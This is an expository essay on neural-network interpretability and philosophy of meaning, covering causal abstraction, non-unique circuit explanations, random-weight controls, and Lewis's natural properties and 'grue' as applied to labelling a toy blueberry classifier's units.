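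Larger networks had more competing interpretations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of gate assignments rose from 38 to 910,000, even though Méloux and colleagues searched only the sparser circuits, and the median number of mappings with a perfect IIA rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one acceptable assignment of gates, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four functions.

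The researchers could not search a realistic network this way. They came closest with a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers were small enough to search and contained 3,209 valid circuits. The researchers accept that the problem might disappear in large language models, but think anyone who expects this needs to explain why.

### What an unrestricted map can match

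In these small networks, each variable matched particular units. In larger networks, researchers usually first transform a whole layer's activations with an alignment map φ. The map must be reversible so that they can swap part of the transformed vector and then convert the result back into ordinary activations. Distributed alignment search trains φ until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. The researcher chooses only what kind of function φ may be.

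Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm can be perfectly aligned with every network, provided that five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- Every layer has some activations that would produce each possible output.
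- The network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network already solves the task.

The last assumption requires the algorithm and the network to give the same outputs on ordinary inputs. The theorem concerns the steps between input and output. Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable for most networks in use, though they note exceptions to the second and third.

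The blueberry classifier can illustrate how the result is possible. Suppose that it has several hidden units, so that each patch produces its own pattern of activations, and that each patch has a file number, which the classifier never receives. Consider an absurd algorithm that asks two questions. The first is whether the file number is odd. The second is whether "Is it odd?" and "Is it green?" have the same answer. The algorithm prints "unripe" if its own two answers match:

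| Patch | Is the number odd? | Do "odd" and "green" have the same answer? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd, green | yes | yes | "unripe" |
| Odd, blue | yes | no | "ripe" |
| Even, green | no | no | "unripe" |
| Even, blue | no | yes | "ripe" |

The outputs are all correct, although file numbers have nothing to do with ripeness. If we take an odd-numbered green patch as the base and an even-numbered patch as the source, and swap in the source's answer to the first question, the algorithm's answers become "no" and "yes", so it prints "ripe". An unrestricted map can contain a table of which patch produces which pattern of activations, so it can turn the base's pattern into that of an even-numbered blue patch, and the classifier will also print "ripe". The same method works for every swap, so the absurd algorithm has an IIA of 1.

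All the information about file numbers came from the map's table. Sutter and colleagues call the perfect map in their proof an extreme form of overfitting, and they do not prove that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

Their experiments show that training can find maps that come close. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm first determines the order of the names and then uses it to choose the recipient. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest had learned the task. With a complex nonlinear map, the algorithm perfectly matched even untrained models of every size. These models had random weights and could not do the task, so they fell outside the theorem's assumptions, but the maps still worked on test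 examples not used to train the maps.

The second task was to judge whether two pairs of vectors had the same relation, meaning that the vectors matched in both pairs or in neither. On a small untrained network, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80 per cent. On a trained one, nonlinear maps did almost perfectly in every layer, but linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in earlier layers. Any conclusion from the linear results that the network had finished using the intermediate variables by the third layer would therefore depend on the choice of map.

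The names task also tested for overfitting, and the learned map failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Testing maps on new kinds of input should therefore expose many spurious alignments, just as new datasets exposed the labels for BERT's neurons as spurious.

### Networks with random weights

An untrained network is a useful control because a method that finds the same structure in a trained network and in one with random weights has not detected anything the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The neuroscientists had run many statistical tests without correcting for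 their number, so some were bound to give positive results by chance.

*Dead Salmons* lists similar results in interpretability. For instance, Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders produce apparently interpretable features from language models with random weights. A plausible label for such a feature may describe a pattern in the text that random processing preserves, and is only weak evidence of what a model learns in training.

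The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on many copies of the network with random weights. If *T* measures how well an explanation fits, and there are *B* random copies, the estimated p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies with } T \ge T_{\text{observed}}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the trained network has to beat every copy to pass the usual threshold of 0.05.

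Méloux and colleagues applied this control to probes trained on each layer of BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, did significantly better than the random copies only in the middle layers. They did not apply the control to alignment maps, so it is unclear how many published results on causal abstraction would survive it.

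They regard random controls as a minimum and propose treating an explanation as a quantity that researchers estimate from data. Researchers would first specify which questions about the network an explanation should answer, which explanations are admissible and how to measure error. The best explanation *e* is then the one with the lowest expected error:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[D\big(q(C),\, S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

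Here *q* is a question about the network *C*, such as what it would output after a given swap. *S<sub>e</sub>(q)* is the explanation's answer, and *D* measures the difference between that answer and the true one. If several explanations tie, researchers should report that uncertainty instead of choosing one. Only some choices of questions and admissible explanations give a single best explanation, apart from differences researchers have agreed to ignore.

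This procedure gives a tie for the blueberry classifier. "The unit stands for green" and "the unit stands for grue" predict the same result for every swap, so *D* is the same for both on every question. Randomised copies would not separate them either, because both labels would have the same score on each copy. The researcher must either ignore the difference between them or exclude "grue" from the admissible explanations at the start.

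### Which maps are acceptable?

The most direct response to the theorem is to restrict the maps, usually to linear ones, on the assumption that networks encode information along directions. This excludes lookup tables like the one for file numbers. It also gave more plausible results on the names task, where the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the larger model's performance, while a nonlinear map had an almost perfect IIA from the start. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but could not turn it into a formal argument for linear maps. They conclude that researchers should decide case by case, based on whatever reason they have to expect linear encoding.

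*Parasite Features* shows that linear maps can also mislead. Return to the classifier with the idle brightness unit, and suppose that some blue patches are bright. Let the colour unit be *a* = 1 for green and −1 for blue, and let the classifier print "unripe" when *a* is positive. Let the idle unit be *b* = 3 for bright patches and −3 for dark ones. A researcher rotates the two units' axes by 45 degrees, so that the new coordinates are proportional to *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, and swaps only the first. For a dark blue base and a bright blue source, the colour unit becomes

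$$a' = \frac{(a_s + b_s) + (a_b - b_b)}{2} = \frac{(-1 + 3) + (-1 + 3)}{2} = 2$$

The classifier now prints "unripe", though neither patch is green. Brightness appears to control the output because the swap carried information from the idle unit into the colour unit. *Parasite Features* calls this a parasite feature. A thorough test would catch it in this small example, since swapping between two bright blue patches leaves the output at "ripe". But the paper also reports parasite features in trained language models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

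The swaps cannot justify a restriction on maps, because both the ordinary map and the one based on file numbers can achieve a perfect score. Philosophers of computation faced this problem before interpretability researchers did. Early accounts said that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping matches the system's states to those of the computation. As Geiger and colleagues recount, "triviality arguments" persuaded many philosophers that this was too permissive. Chalmers replied by requiring the causal relations among the system's parts to match the structure of the computation. Causal abstraction makes that requirement precise, but one still has to say which parts count.

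Whether the file-number map is more complicated than the ordinary one depends on the variables one starts with. It is more complicated if "green" is among them. Geiger and colleagues give an example with two algorithms. The first checks whether its first two inputs are equal and whether its last two are equal, then compares the results. The second also checks the first two inputs, but then works out the final answer in a single step and copies it to the output. One can recover the result of the check on the last two inputs from the first check and the final answer, and the final answer from the two checks. Each algorithm's set of variables can therefore define the other's, just as "green" and "blue" can define "grue" and "bleen", and vice versa.

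Someone who prefers one set has to regard some variables as more suitable than others. Geiger and colleagues say that which maps are admissible is intertwined with what the system represents. If so, an interpreter cannot settle on a map first and then use it to discover what the units stand for. The preference could come from a theory of natural properties or from an engineering assumption about how networks store information, and in either case it would precede the test.

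### More criteria, or more than one explanation

Researchers can also require an explanation to meet several criteria at once. Swapping the brightness unit alone would show that the unit does nothing, new inputs would expose many lookup tables, and random controls would rule out patterns that do not depend on training. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues recommend combining different kinds of evidence and suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They are more doubtful about preferring the simplest circuit, since it seems arbitrary to dismiss a completely different explanation for using one more unit.

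Combining criteria is good practice, and it would exclude most of the misleading explanations in this section. But none of these criteria can exclude "grue" as a description of what the unit stands for, because "green" does no better on any of them.

Alternatively, researchers can accept several explanations, as physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. Méloux and colleagues mention a dispute over distributed alignment search. Critics warned that the swaps it finds might work through pathways that are normally dormant, and defenders replied that people could still use the resulting explanations to predict and control the network. On this view, an explanation is good enough if it serves its purpose. *Dead Salmons* takes a similar view but adds that once researchers have fixed the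 purpose and the measure of error, there is an objective answer to which explanation does best.

This is a sensible attitude to many of the rival circuits. If two units can each play the same part in computing XOR, there may be no reason to call only one of them the real location of that step. The attitude also suits someone who only wants to control the blueberry classifier, since they would make the same interventions whether the label was "green" or "grue". It is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether the classifier is right, because which activations count as errors depends on the label. Developers need to answer the same kind of question when they ask whether a model's "deception" feature has given a false alarm.

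## Natural properties as the deciding constraint

Recorded activations, new inputs and interventions all fit "the unit stands for green" and "the unit stands for grue" equally well. David Lewis looked for the difference in the properties themselves. He thought that green things resemble one another more than grue things do, and that this makes green a better candidate for what a word or thought is about.

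### A minority of properties

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, began by counting any class of things as a property. For example, the class made up of the Eiffel Tower, one particular sparrow and every green berry in France is a property. Any two things, whether two electrons or an electron and an opera house, then share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others. Properties of this kind therefore can't explain why some things are alike. They also can't explain what things cause, since almost all of them are causally irrelevant.

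Lewis therefore singled out a small minority of properties as natural. Things that share a natural property really are alike, and natural properties account for what things can cause. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, for example, being electrically charged is more natural than being electrically charged and not part of a fish, and consisting entirely of carbon dioxide is more natural than being a cappuccino.

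The perfectly natural properties rank highest. Lewis expected physics to discover them, and his examples included mass and charge. Other properties are natural to some degree. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis ranked four classes from most to least natural: silver things, metal things, green things and grue things. Even grue things rank far above most classes, which are too miscellaneous for anyone to describe.

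He left open what makes a property perfectly natural. Things with the property might literally have something in common, which philosophers call a universal. The property's naturalness might instead be a basic fact with no further explanation, or it might depend on how things resemble one another. But he insisted that the distinction is objective, and that people do not make a property natural by taking an interest in it.

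Putnam called this talk of elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis replied that anyone who takes physics at face value already accepts the distinction between elite classes and the rest, because physicists claim to discover which properties are fundamental. He asked what that part of physics would be about if all classes had equal status.

Lewis also thought that philosophers who explain meaning by causation need natural properties. Suppose fast-moving molecules in a pan melt some butter. The pan also has the property of containing whatever plays the role of heat, which in another possible world might be a fluid. Lewis denied that this second property also melts the butter, because it is too disjunctive and depends too much on things outside the pan. Someone who says that a patch activated the blueberry unit because it was green, and not because it was grue, makes a similar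 choice about which properties can be causes.

### Balancing fit against eligibility

An interpretation of a language has to fit what its speakers say and do. Lewis added that it should also assign eligible meanings, which are the more natural ones, and that the correct interpretation best balances the two. Eligibility alone would make "cat" refer to something like electrons. Lewis used this overall balance to explain why people had words for cats and stars long before they had words for the properties of quarks.

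David Lewis suggested that chains of definitions connect less natural properties to perfectly natural ones. The chain is long for cats and puddles, and far longer for a miscellaneous class. In *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, the philosopher J. Robert G. Williams turns this into a procedure. It uses a language with some logical vocabulary, whose only predicates name perfectly natural properties. As a rough measure, each property's score is the number of connectives, such as "and" and "not", in its shortest definition in that language. An interpretation's total is the sum of the scores for all the words it covers, and a lower total means a more eligible interpretation.

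Lewis gave no formula for the balance, but a simple one would choose the interpretation *I* with the lowest value of

$$K(I) = w\,E(I) + N(I)$$

where *E* is the number of errors that the interpretation implies, *N* is the total number of connectives, and *w* is how many connectives one error is worth.

Return to the case in which 30 of the blueberry classifier's 1,000 patches from before 2030 were green but in deep shadow, and failed to activate the unit. Suppose that "green" and "blue" each take 1,000 connectives to define, "in deep shadow" takes 500, and "first examined before 1 January 2030" takes 5,000. These numbers are invented. "Grue" means "green and examined early, or blue and not examined early", which uses four connectives in addition to those in its parts:

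| Label | Errors | Connectives | *K* if *w* = 10 | *K* if *w* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | 30 | 1,000 | 1,300 | 1,600 |
| green and not in deep shadow | 0 | 1,502 | 1,502 | 1,502 |
| grue | 30 | 12,004 | 12,304 | 12,604 |

"Green" beats "grue" at any value of *w*, because the two labels imply the same errors on these patches and "grue" has the longer definition, so this comparison can be settled before 2030. The choice between "green" and "green and not in deep shadow" does depend on *w*. If an error is worth fewer than about 17 connectives, "green" wins and the unit made 30 mistakes. Above that, the label with the exception wins and the unit made none. Lewis accepted that the terms of trade are vague and that some indeterminacy would remain, and in a case like this it affects whether the network has ever made a mistake.

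The theory allows "grue" as a label. Suppose another classifier did receive dates, and its unit was active on green patches before 2030 and on blue ones afterwards. Across 2,000 patches, half from each period, the label "green" would produce 1,000 errors and "grue" none. With *w* = 20, the total would be 21,000 for "green" and 12,004 for "grue", so "grue" would be the right label.

Lewis answered Kripke's sceptic in the same way. He argued that quus is "worse by a disjunction" than plus, so a person whose mental states fit both means plus by default. Someone could still intend to compute quus, for instance by resolving to do so from tomorrow, because plus would then fit their mental states badly.

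### The cost of a permutation

Permuted interpretations lose on length too, though by very different amounts. In the world of the berry, the leaf and the cup, the new "green" is true of whatever follows a green thing in the cycle. Its definition has to include the definition of green as well as a list of which object follows which. For an arbitrary permutation of *n* objects, the list has *n* entries such as "*y* is the berry and *x* is the leaf", with *n* − 1 "ors" between them. One more "and" adds that *y* is green, so the extra cost is

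$$n + (n - 1) + 1 = 2n$$

connectives. That is 6 for three objects and 2 billion for a billion objects, and the interpretation incurs the cost again for every other predicate that it permutes.

Quine's rule pairs each object with the rest of the universe, so it can be stated without listing the pairs. "The universe minus a green thing" takes only a few more symbols than "a green thing". The two interpretations fit the evidence equally well, so in principle even this small difference in length is enough to favour the shorter one. But a difference this small is hard to trust when nobody can measure the lengths.

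In a footnote, Lewis considered Quine's other candidates for what "rabbit" might refer to, including brief stages in a rabbit's life, attached parts of a rabbit, and the single scattered object that all rabbits make up. He thought these were only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all, and he left open how much indeterminacy remains.

He said more about objects that differ in their boundaries. He compared a cat named Bruce with a cat-shaped chunk of air and other matter that always stays a few steps behind Bruce. Bruce is the better referent because density and chemical composition change abruptly at his boundary, while little changes at the edge of the chunk. This argument is weaker against Quine's rule, since Bruce and the rest of the universe have the same boundary.

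### How long is the definition of "green"?

No one has defined "green" in terms of mass and charge. A definition that matched human judgement would probably have to describe people as well as surfaces, because the human visual system adjusts colours for the lighting it assumes. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner recalls a photograph of a dress that some people saw as blue and others as gold, even though the light was the same.

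The description "reflects mainly light with wavelengths between 500 and 570 nanometres" is much shorter. If eligibility depends on length, this property could be more eligible than green as the content of the blueberry unit, which receives its colour values from a camera and not from an eye. That might even be the correct result, but the ordinary label would then be wrong for a reason unrelated to "grue".

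The measure also depends on the logical vocabulary. If the language has "or", then "A or B" uses one connective and "A and not B" uses two, so the first is more natural. The sample vocabulary in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* has "and" and "not" but no "or". There, "A or B" becomes "not (not A and not B)", which uses four connectives, so "A and not B" is more natural. Williams mentions Ted Sider's proposal that logical words can also be more or less natural, which would single out one vocabulary as correct. He notes that this goes beyond what Lewis had available.

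A property with a short definition can also seem less natural than one with a long definition. Lewis thought that being metallic is fairly natural because the metals form a close-knit family. If the definition of "metallic" has to list dozens of metals, then "gold or helium" is far shorter, although gold and helium have little in common.

Physics provides a different kind of example. The mechanical energy of a falling stone is

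$$mgh + \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

where *m* is its mass, *g* the strength of gravity, *h* its height and *v* its speed. To someone who had never studied physics, this sum might look as contrived as "grue". But it stays the same as the stone falls, apart from the effect of air resistance, and it is one of the most useful quantities in science. If we replace the square with a cube, the formula is no longer and the quantity is useless.

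People can disagree about eligibility even when the candidates are physical quantities. The philosopher Hartry Field argued that nothing in Newton's use of "mass" decided between rest mass and relativistic mass, which increases with an object's speed. Physicists distinguished the two only later. Williams thinks many people today would say that Newton meant rest mass, because it is more physically interesting. Lewis cited the same example as a case where a word refers equally to both quantities.

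These difficulties matter more when two candidates are about equally natural than when the choice is between green and grue. The shortest definition of grue presumably includes definitions of green, blue and examining something, so it is longer than the definition of green. This ranking could be reversed, by Goodman's symmetry, if the basic vocabulary were itself grue-like, with terms such as "mass until 2030 and charge afterwards". Lewis rules this out by saying that mass is perfectly natural and the substitute is not. He therefore excludes grue by openly assuming that some properties are more natural than others. Some philosophers have tried to keep his other theories without this assumption, and *No Work For a Theory of Universals* (2015) examines versions of his accounts of laws, causation and reference that do without natural properties.

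### Interpretations made of numbers

Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, defended Lewis's proposal against the charge that it is ad hoc, but argued that it has severe limitations. His central case is an interpretation on which ordinary sentences are about a mathematical structure. The structure is built so that every sentence people accept is true of it and the words pick out very natural parts of it.

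The difficulty appears in a toy interpretation on which "Berry" refers to the number 2, "Leaf" to 4 and "Cup" to 3, and "green" is true of even numbers. "Berry is green" and "Leaf is green" are then true and "Cup is green" is false, as on the ordinary interpretation. The definition of "even" is very short (a number is even if it is the sum of some whole number and itself), while any definition of "green" in terms of physics is enormous. If shorter definitions make for more eligible meanings, the numerical interpretation is more eligible than the ordinary one.

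In Lewis's reply to Putnam, an interpretation only had to make a body of accepted theory true. If it also had to fit what would be true in other circumstances, the toy interpretation would be excluded, because "Leaf is green" would have been false if the leaf had turned brown, whereas 4 would still have been even.

The journal published Williams's paper with two commentaries, including John Hawthorne's "Craziness and Metasemantics". In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Brian Weatherson says that neither commentator questioned whether Lewis held the theory Williams attacked. Weatherson does question this, and he argues that Lewis's real theory excludes the mathematical interpretation.

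In Weatherson's example, a man called O'Leary says "The beer is in the fridge". If O'Leary is speaking the mathematical language, he is making a complicated claim about an abstract structure, and he probably doesn't know enough mathematics to have a reason for making it. Weatherson admits that this argument may be too quick, because the mathematical claim is true in all possible circumstances, and on Lewis's view of belief everyone believes such truths.

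His second argument concerns O'Leary's friend Daniels, who hears the remark and walks to the fridge. The walk makes sense if Daniels wants beer and has just learned where it is, but not if he has been told something about numbers. Michael Morreau suggested that the walk could itself be a mathematical statement in some elaborate sign language. Weatherson answered that when he heard the mayor of New York announce an evacuation of Lower Manhattan before a hurricane, he packed up and left with his family, including an infant. He would not have gone to that trouble to make a mathematical statement to a mayor who could not see him.

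This objection has a close counterpart in neural networks, where numerical interpretations are not far-fetched. The blueberry unit receives numbers for the amounts of green and blue that the camera recorded. Suppose it is active when 0.9 times the green number minus 0.7 times the blue number exceeds 0.1. A label that states this rule would beat every label in the table above, because it has a very short definition and fits every activation, including those for the 30 patches in deep shadow.

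Weatherson's reply depends on someone who acts on what they hear, for example by walking to a fridge, and the hidden unit does nothing comparable. The fruit pickers do act on the classifier's output, leaving a berry on the bush when it prints "unripe", so there is a good reason to interpret the output as being about berries. It is less clear that this reason extends to a unit inside the network. An interpreter could require a unit's content to be about something outside the network, but that would be a constraint in addition to naturalness.

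### Did Lewis hold this theory?

Lewis is usually credited with the view that a word means the most natural property that roughly fits its use. Wolfgang Schwarz has argued that this is a misreading. Lewis developed his theory of linguistic meaning before he had any notion of natural properties, and he never said he was giving it up. Weatherson takes a middle position, on which naturalness affects meaning only by affecting what it is reasonable to believe.

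The texts give this reading some support. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis said he was discussing language on Putnam's terms, and that it would be better to start with thought. At the end of *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, he started with thought and found that the same problem arises there.

A jeweller might be 90 per cent confident that all emeralds are green and 1 per cent confident that they are all grue. An interpreter could pair each possible world where emeralds are green with one where they are grue and the jeweller has the same evidence and behaves the same way. The interpreter could then swap the jeweller's confidence in the paired worlds, and how much the jeweller would like each of them to be actual. The new beliefs and desires would make the same actions rational as the old ones, so the jeweller's behaviour cannot rule them out. Lewis's solution was a principle of charity,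 which favours attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who has lived that person's life, such as the belief that emeralds are green.

Weatherson argues that this requires a different kind of naturalness from the kind that matters in physics. Everything in a world where all emeralds are green, including the oceans and the Moon, has the property of being in such a world, so sharing that property makes things hardly any more alike. The same is true of being in a world where all emeralds are grue. Neither property is much more natural than the other in the sense that concerns likeness and laws, which Weatherson calls metaphysical naturalness. But we need less evidence to believe that we are in a world where all emeralds are green, so that property is more natural in a second sense, which Weatherson calls epistemic naturalness.

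A property can also be natural in the metaphysical sense without being natural in the epistemic sense. Being an electron is very natural metaphysically, but Weatherson doubts that anyone could reasonably generalise from one electron's mass to that of others without already knowing that it is natural. He argues that we need epistemic naturalness whatever we think about metaphysics. Otherwise, the green emeralds that people have examined would support "green if examined and purple if not" as strongly as "green", and the same would be true with any other colour in place of purple, so we could learn nothing about the colour of the next emerald.

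He accepts that the popular version of Lewis's theory works as a rule of thumb. If we already know what most of a language means, we can usually find the meaning of one more predicate by looking for a natural property that fits its use. An interpreter is in a similar position when labelling a single feature in a well-understood circuit, but not when labelling everything at once.

### From people to network features

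Some parts of Lewis's theory apply easily to networks. He assigned content to a state by its typical causes and effects, regardless of what the state is made of. For example, a state typically caused by round things in front of the eyes is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round. The blueberry unit has typical causes and effects of this kind.

The principle of charity does not apply to a hidden unit, which has no beliefs, but it may apply to a large language model that plans and acts, if the model has anything like beliefs. Even then, it would apply first to the model as a whole, and an interpreter would have to work out what it implies for each feature.

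An interpreter who applied the theory directly to features would need a list of candidate labels, a vocabulary for measuring the length of their definitions and a penalty for errors. Labellers already make rough versions of these choices when they limit descriptions to 20 words and accept a score below 100 per cent. But they measure length in English words, whereas Lewis measures distance from the fundamental properties of physics. A short English word such as "deception" would have an immense definition in physical terms.

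Lewis warned against treating it as a psychological discovery that people mostly think about natural properties. He thought that part of what it is to have a content is to be assigned it by an interpretation that scores well on naturalness. Applied to networks, his theory does not depend on evidence that they tend to learn natural properties. It would favour "green" over "grue" even if most networks turned out to respond to very odd properties. Those odd responses would count as evidence about fit, and would sometimes be enough to make an odd label correct.

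### Whose natural properties?

A planet could have several small suns that give green light all the time and a large blue sun that rises and sets. White stones there would look green before the blue sun rises and blue afterwards. The inhabitants might have an ordinary word for things that change in this way, which an English speaker might translate as "grue". The translation sounds disjunctive, but the stones have something in common, because they all reflect both green and blue light, and on Earth we call them white.

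An odd description can therefore pick out a natural property. The planet's inhabitants notice a different likeness from the one obvious to us, but the likeness they notice exists on our planet too. Goodman's "grue" is still not a natural property, because it depends on when someone first examined a thing. No arrangement of suns makes an emerald first examined in 2027 resemble a sapphire first examined in 2031.

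In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund treats grue-like words as the mildest way an AI system's language could be strange. He thinks such words are clearly possible, and that some human language may already have one that would look grue-like to English speakers. A stranger language might have no names or predicates, or its sentences might be neither true nor false. Lewis's theory would be hard to apply to such a language, since it ranks things and properties as candidates for what names and predicates refer to. Labelling also assumes that a feature stands for something a word or phrase could describe.

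Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine an AI system that looks for the cause of falling lifespans in a community. It finds a factor that is present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. Human languages may have no word or phrase for this factor. People could introduce a word such as "gloobish". It could mean "has the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes", or it could stand directly for the property, with the system serving only to identify it.

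The second option requires a fact about which property the system has picked out, and "gloobish until 2030" is already a rival candidate. On Lewis's theory, the right candidate is the most natural one that fits. The patients, the birds and the weather might share an unknown physical condition, and then the property could be very natural even though people see only a set of unrelated things. If they have nothing in common, people are right to see them that way. A standard based on human similarity judgements would reject the property in both cases.

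Such a property may not be real even if it is useful for prediction. Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that image classifiers can rely on patterns that people cannot see. Buckner warns that some of these patterns may be artefacts, by-products of how the network processes its input, rather than properties of the things in the pictures. He gives the example of visual migraines he had while living in Germany, which occurred only when he cycled through one particular forest, probably because of the flickering sunlight. The jagged shape in his vision perfectly predicted that he was in the forest, though it was not a property of the forest.

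Buckner suggests identifying artefacts by checking whether networks with different designs find the same pattern, and whether acting on the pattern changes anything else. Migraine medicine, for example, would have removed the jagged shape and left the forest as it was. He also warns against dismissing a pattern because people cannot perceive it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see striking contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us.

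Whether something counts as an artefact can also depend on the purpose. A lens flare is usually a flaw in a photograph, but the director J. J. Abrams deliberately put hundreds of them in a *Star Trek* film, where they are part of the intended image.

Suppose the blueberry classifier's camera also recorded ultraviolet light, and its hidden unit responded to a combination of green and ultraviolet that birds can see. A physicist might label the unit with the two wavelength bands, while most people would label it "green" and a grower would label it "unripe". If naturalness is a fact about the world, as Lewis thought, the physicist's label may well be the most eligible. If naturalness is relative to a species, the right label depends on who is interpreting the network, and a bird's label would be as legitimate as ours. The number of mistakes the unit had made would then also depend on the interpreter.

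Weatherson leaves room for something like this relative view of epistemic naturalness, which he suggests might depend on how people actually generalise or on which properties tend to occur together in the world. Lewis rejected the idea that our interests make properties natural, because he thought we need natural properties to explain how our interests have any content. For example, a sceptic can give the grower's purpose a grue-like reading as easily as they can give one to the developers' instructions.

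## Accounts of content that do without natural properties

Lewis excluded "grue" by openly assuming that some properties are more natural than others. Other philosophers explain content by appealing to truth, causes, functions, good reasoning or public language, none of which obviously needs that assumption. We can test such an account by stating its rule, applying it to the blueberry classifier and seeing whether it selects "green" over "grue". If it does, we can then check whether the rule or our application of it relied on a preference for some properties over others.

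The choice of account also affects what counts as evidence. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, make this point about debates over language models in general, where unstated assumptions about meaning often determine which findings people treat as relevant. Someone who thinks a feature's content depends on its present correlations can study the trained network alone, while someone who thinks it depends on why training produced the feature also needs to know about the training.

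### Charity and the disjunction problem

The philosopher Donald Davidson made the principle of charity central to his theory of interpretation. Under this principle, an interpreter should prefer readings on which a speaker is mostly right. The corresponding rule for a hidden unit is to choose the label under which the unit makes the fewest errors. This rule favoured "green" over "grue" on the 2,000 patches described earlier, half of which were first examined after 2029.

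This result depends on the later patches. If the grower scraps the classifier in 2028, the classifier will never receive them, and the two labels will stay tied. An interpreter can break the tie by also counting what the unit would have done with them. The unit receives no dates, so it would have been active on a green patch first examined in 2031, which would have been an error if it stood for grue. This step does not require green to be a natural property.

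However, as the example of green patches in deep shadow showed, the rule also favours labels tailored to whatever the unit does. If blue patches activate the unit under a yellow lamp, most people would say that the lamp causes the classifier to make a mistake, but the rule favours the label "green, or blue under a yellow lamp". Under the label "whatever activates the unit", no unit in any network would ever make a mistake.

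The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised the disjunction problem against theories of content. If a state represents everything that causes it, nobody can ever misrepresent anything. Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse on a dark night, for example, would be correctly thinking of something that is either a horse or a cow on a dark night.

Davidson applied charity to whole speakers, which helps a little, because an interpreter can accept one mistake to avoid several others. In a large network, an interpreter could accept that one feature is sometimes wrong if the other labels then fit better. But the kind of relabelling Quine and Putnam described preserves the truth value of every sentence, and therefore the number of truths, so charity cannot exclude it.

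Charity therefore excludes "grue" without natural properties, but the same rule favours the label "whatever activates the unit" over "green". To exclude that label too, an interpreter has to restrict the candidates. Lewis's eligibility would be one restriction. On the informational, causal and functional accounts, the restriction would come from the unit's connections with the world.

### Information

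Informational theories hold that an internal state can represent only what it carries information about, in the way that smoke carries information about fire. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), survey these and other theories to assess whether language models have internal representations. They quote the philosopher Fred Dretske's definition, under which a state carries the information that something is so if, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability that it is so is 1.

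If the blueberry unit is active on a patch first examined before 2030, the patch is certain to be both green and grue. Across all 2,000 patches, if the unit is active, the patch is still certain to be green, but the probability that it is grue falls to 0.5.

Other theorists prefer measures based on entropy. One such measure is mutual information, the number of bits that the unit's state *A* provides about a property *X*:

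$$I(A;X) = \sum_{a,x} P(a,x)\,\log_2\frac{P(a,x)}{P(a)\,P(x)}$$

| Property | Patches first examined before *t* | All 2,000 patches |
|---|---|---|
| green | 0.97 bits | 0.97 bits |
| grue | 0.97 bits | 0 bits |

The value is zero because, among the 2,000 patches, exactly half of those that activate the unit are grue, and so are exactly half of those that don't. Someone who learned that the unit was active, but not the date, would learn nothing about whether the patch was grue.

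This strongly supports "green" without relying on natural properties. But it depends on including the later patches, so it has the same drawback as charity. If the yellow lamp can also activate the unit, the unit carries more information about "whatever activates the unit" than about green.

On Dretske's theory, a state represents whatever it carries information about at the end of a learning period, so it can be wrong afterwards. If the developers trained the classifier in daylight, its later response to a blue patch under a yellow lamp is a mistake. However, they also trained it before 2030, when the unit carried exactly as much information about grue as about green, so its responses during learning don't exclude "grue". Counting its later responses as well would exclude "grue" but leave no room for mistakes.

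### Causes and laws

According to causal theories, a state stands for what causes it, at least in normal conditions. These theories work well for determining which individual a state stands for. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a photograph of one identical twin resembles both twins but shows the one who stood in front of the camera.

The same reasoning can connect a language model with things it has never encountered. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, observe that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because of what others have said and written. They see a language model as one more link in such a chain of testimony. So a causal chain leads from the Golden Gate Bridge, through people who saw it and wrote about it, to the feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. This is a reason to label the feature with that bridge rather than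 with an object that a permutation substitutes for it.

The causal chain is less help in choosing between green and grue, because both are properties of the same berry. Causal theories also have to allow for more than direct causes. In an example that Goldstein and Levinstein take from Dennis Stampe, a barometer represents a coming storm although neither causes the other, since low pressure causes both. If common causes count, the blueberry unit could stand for other properties, such as hardness, because immaturity makes a berry both green and hard.

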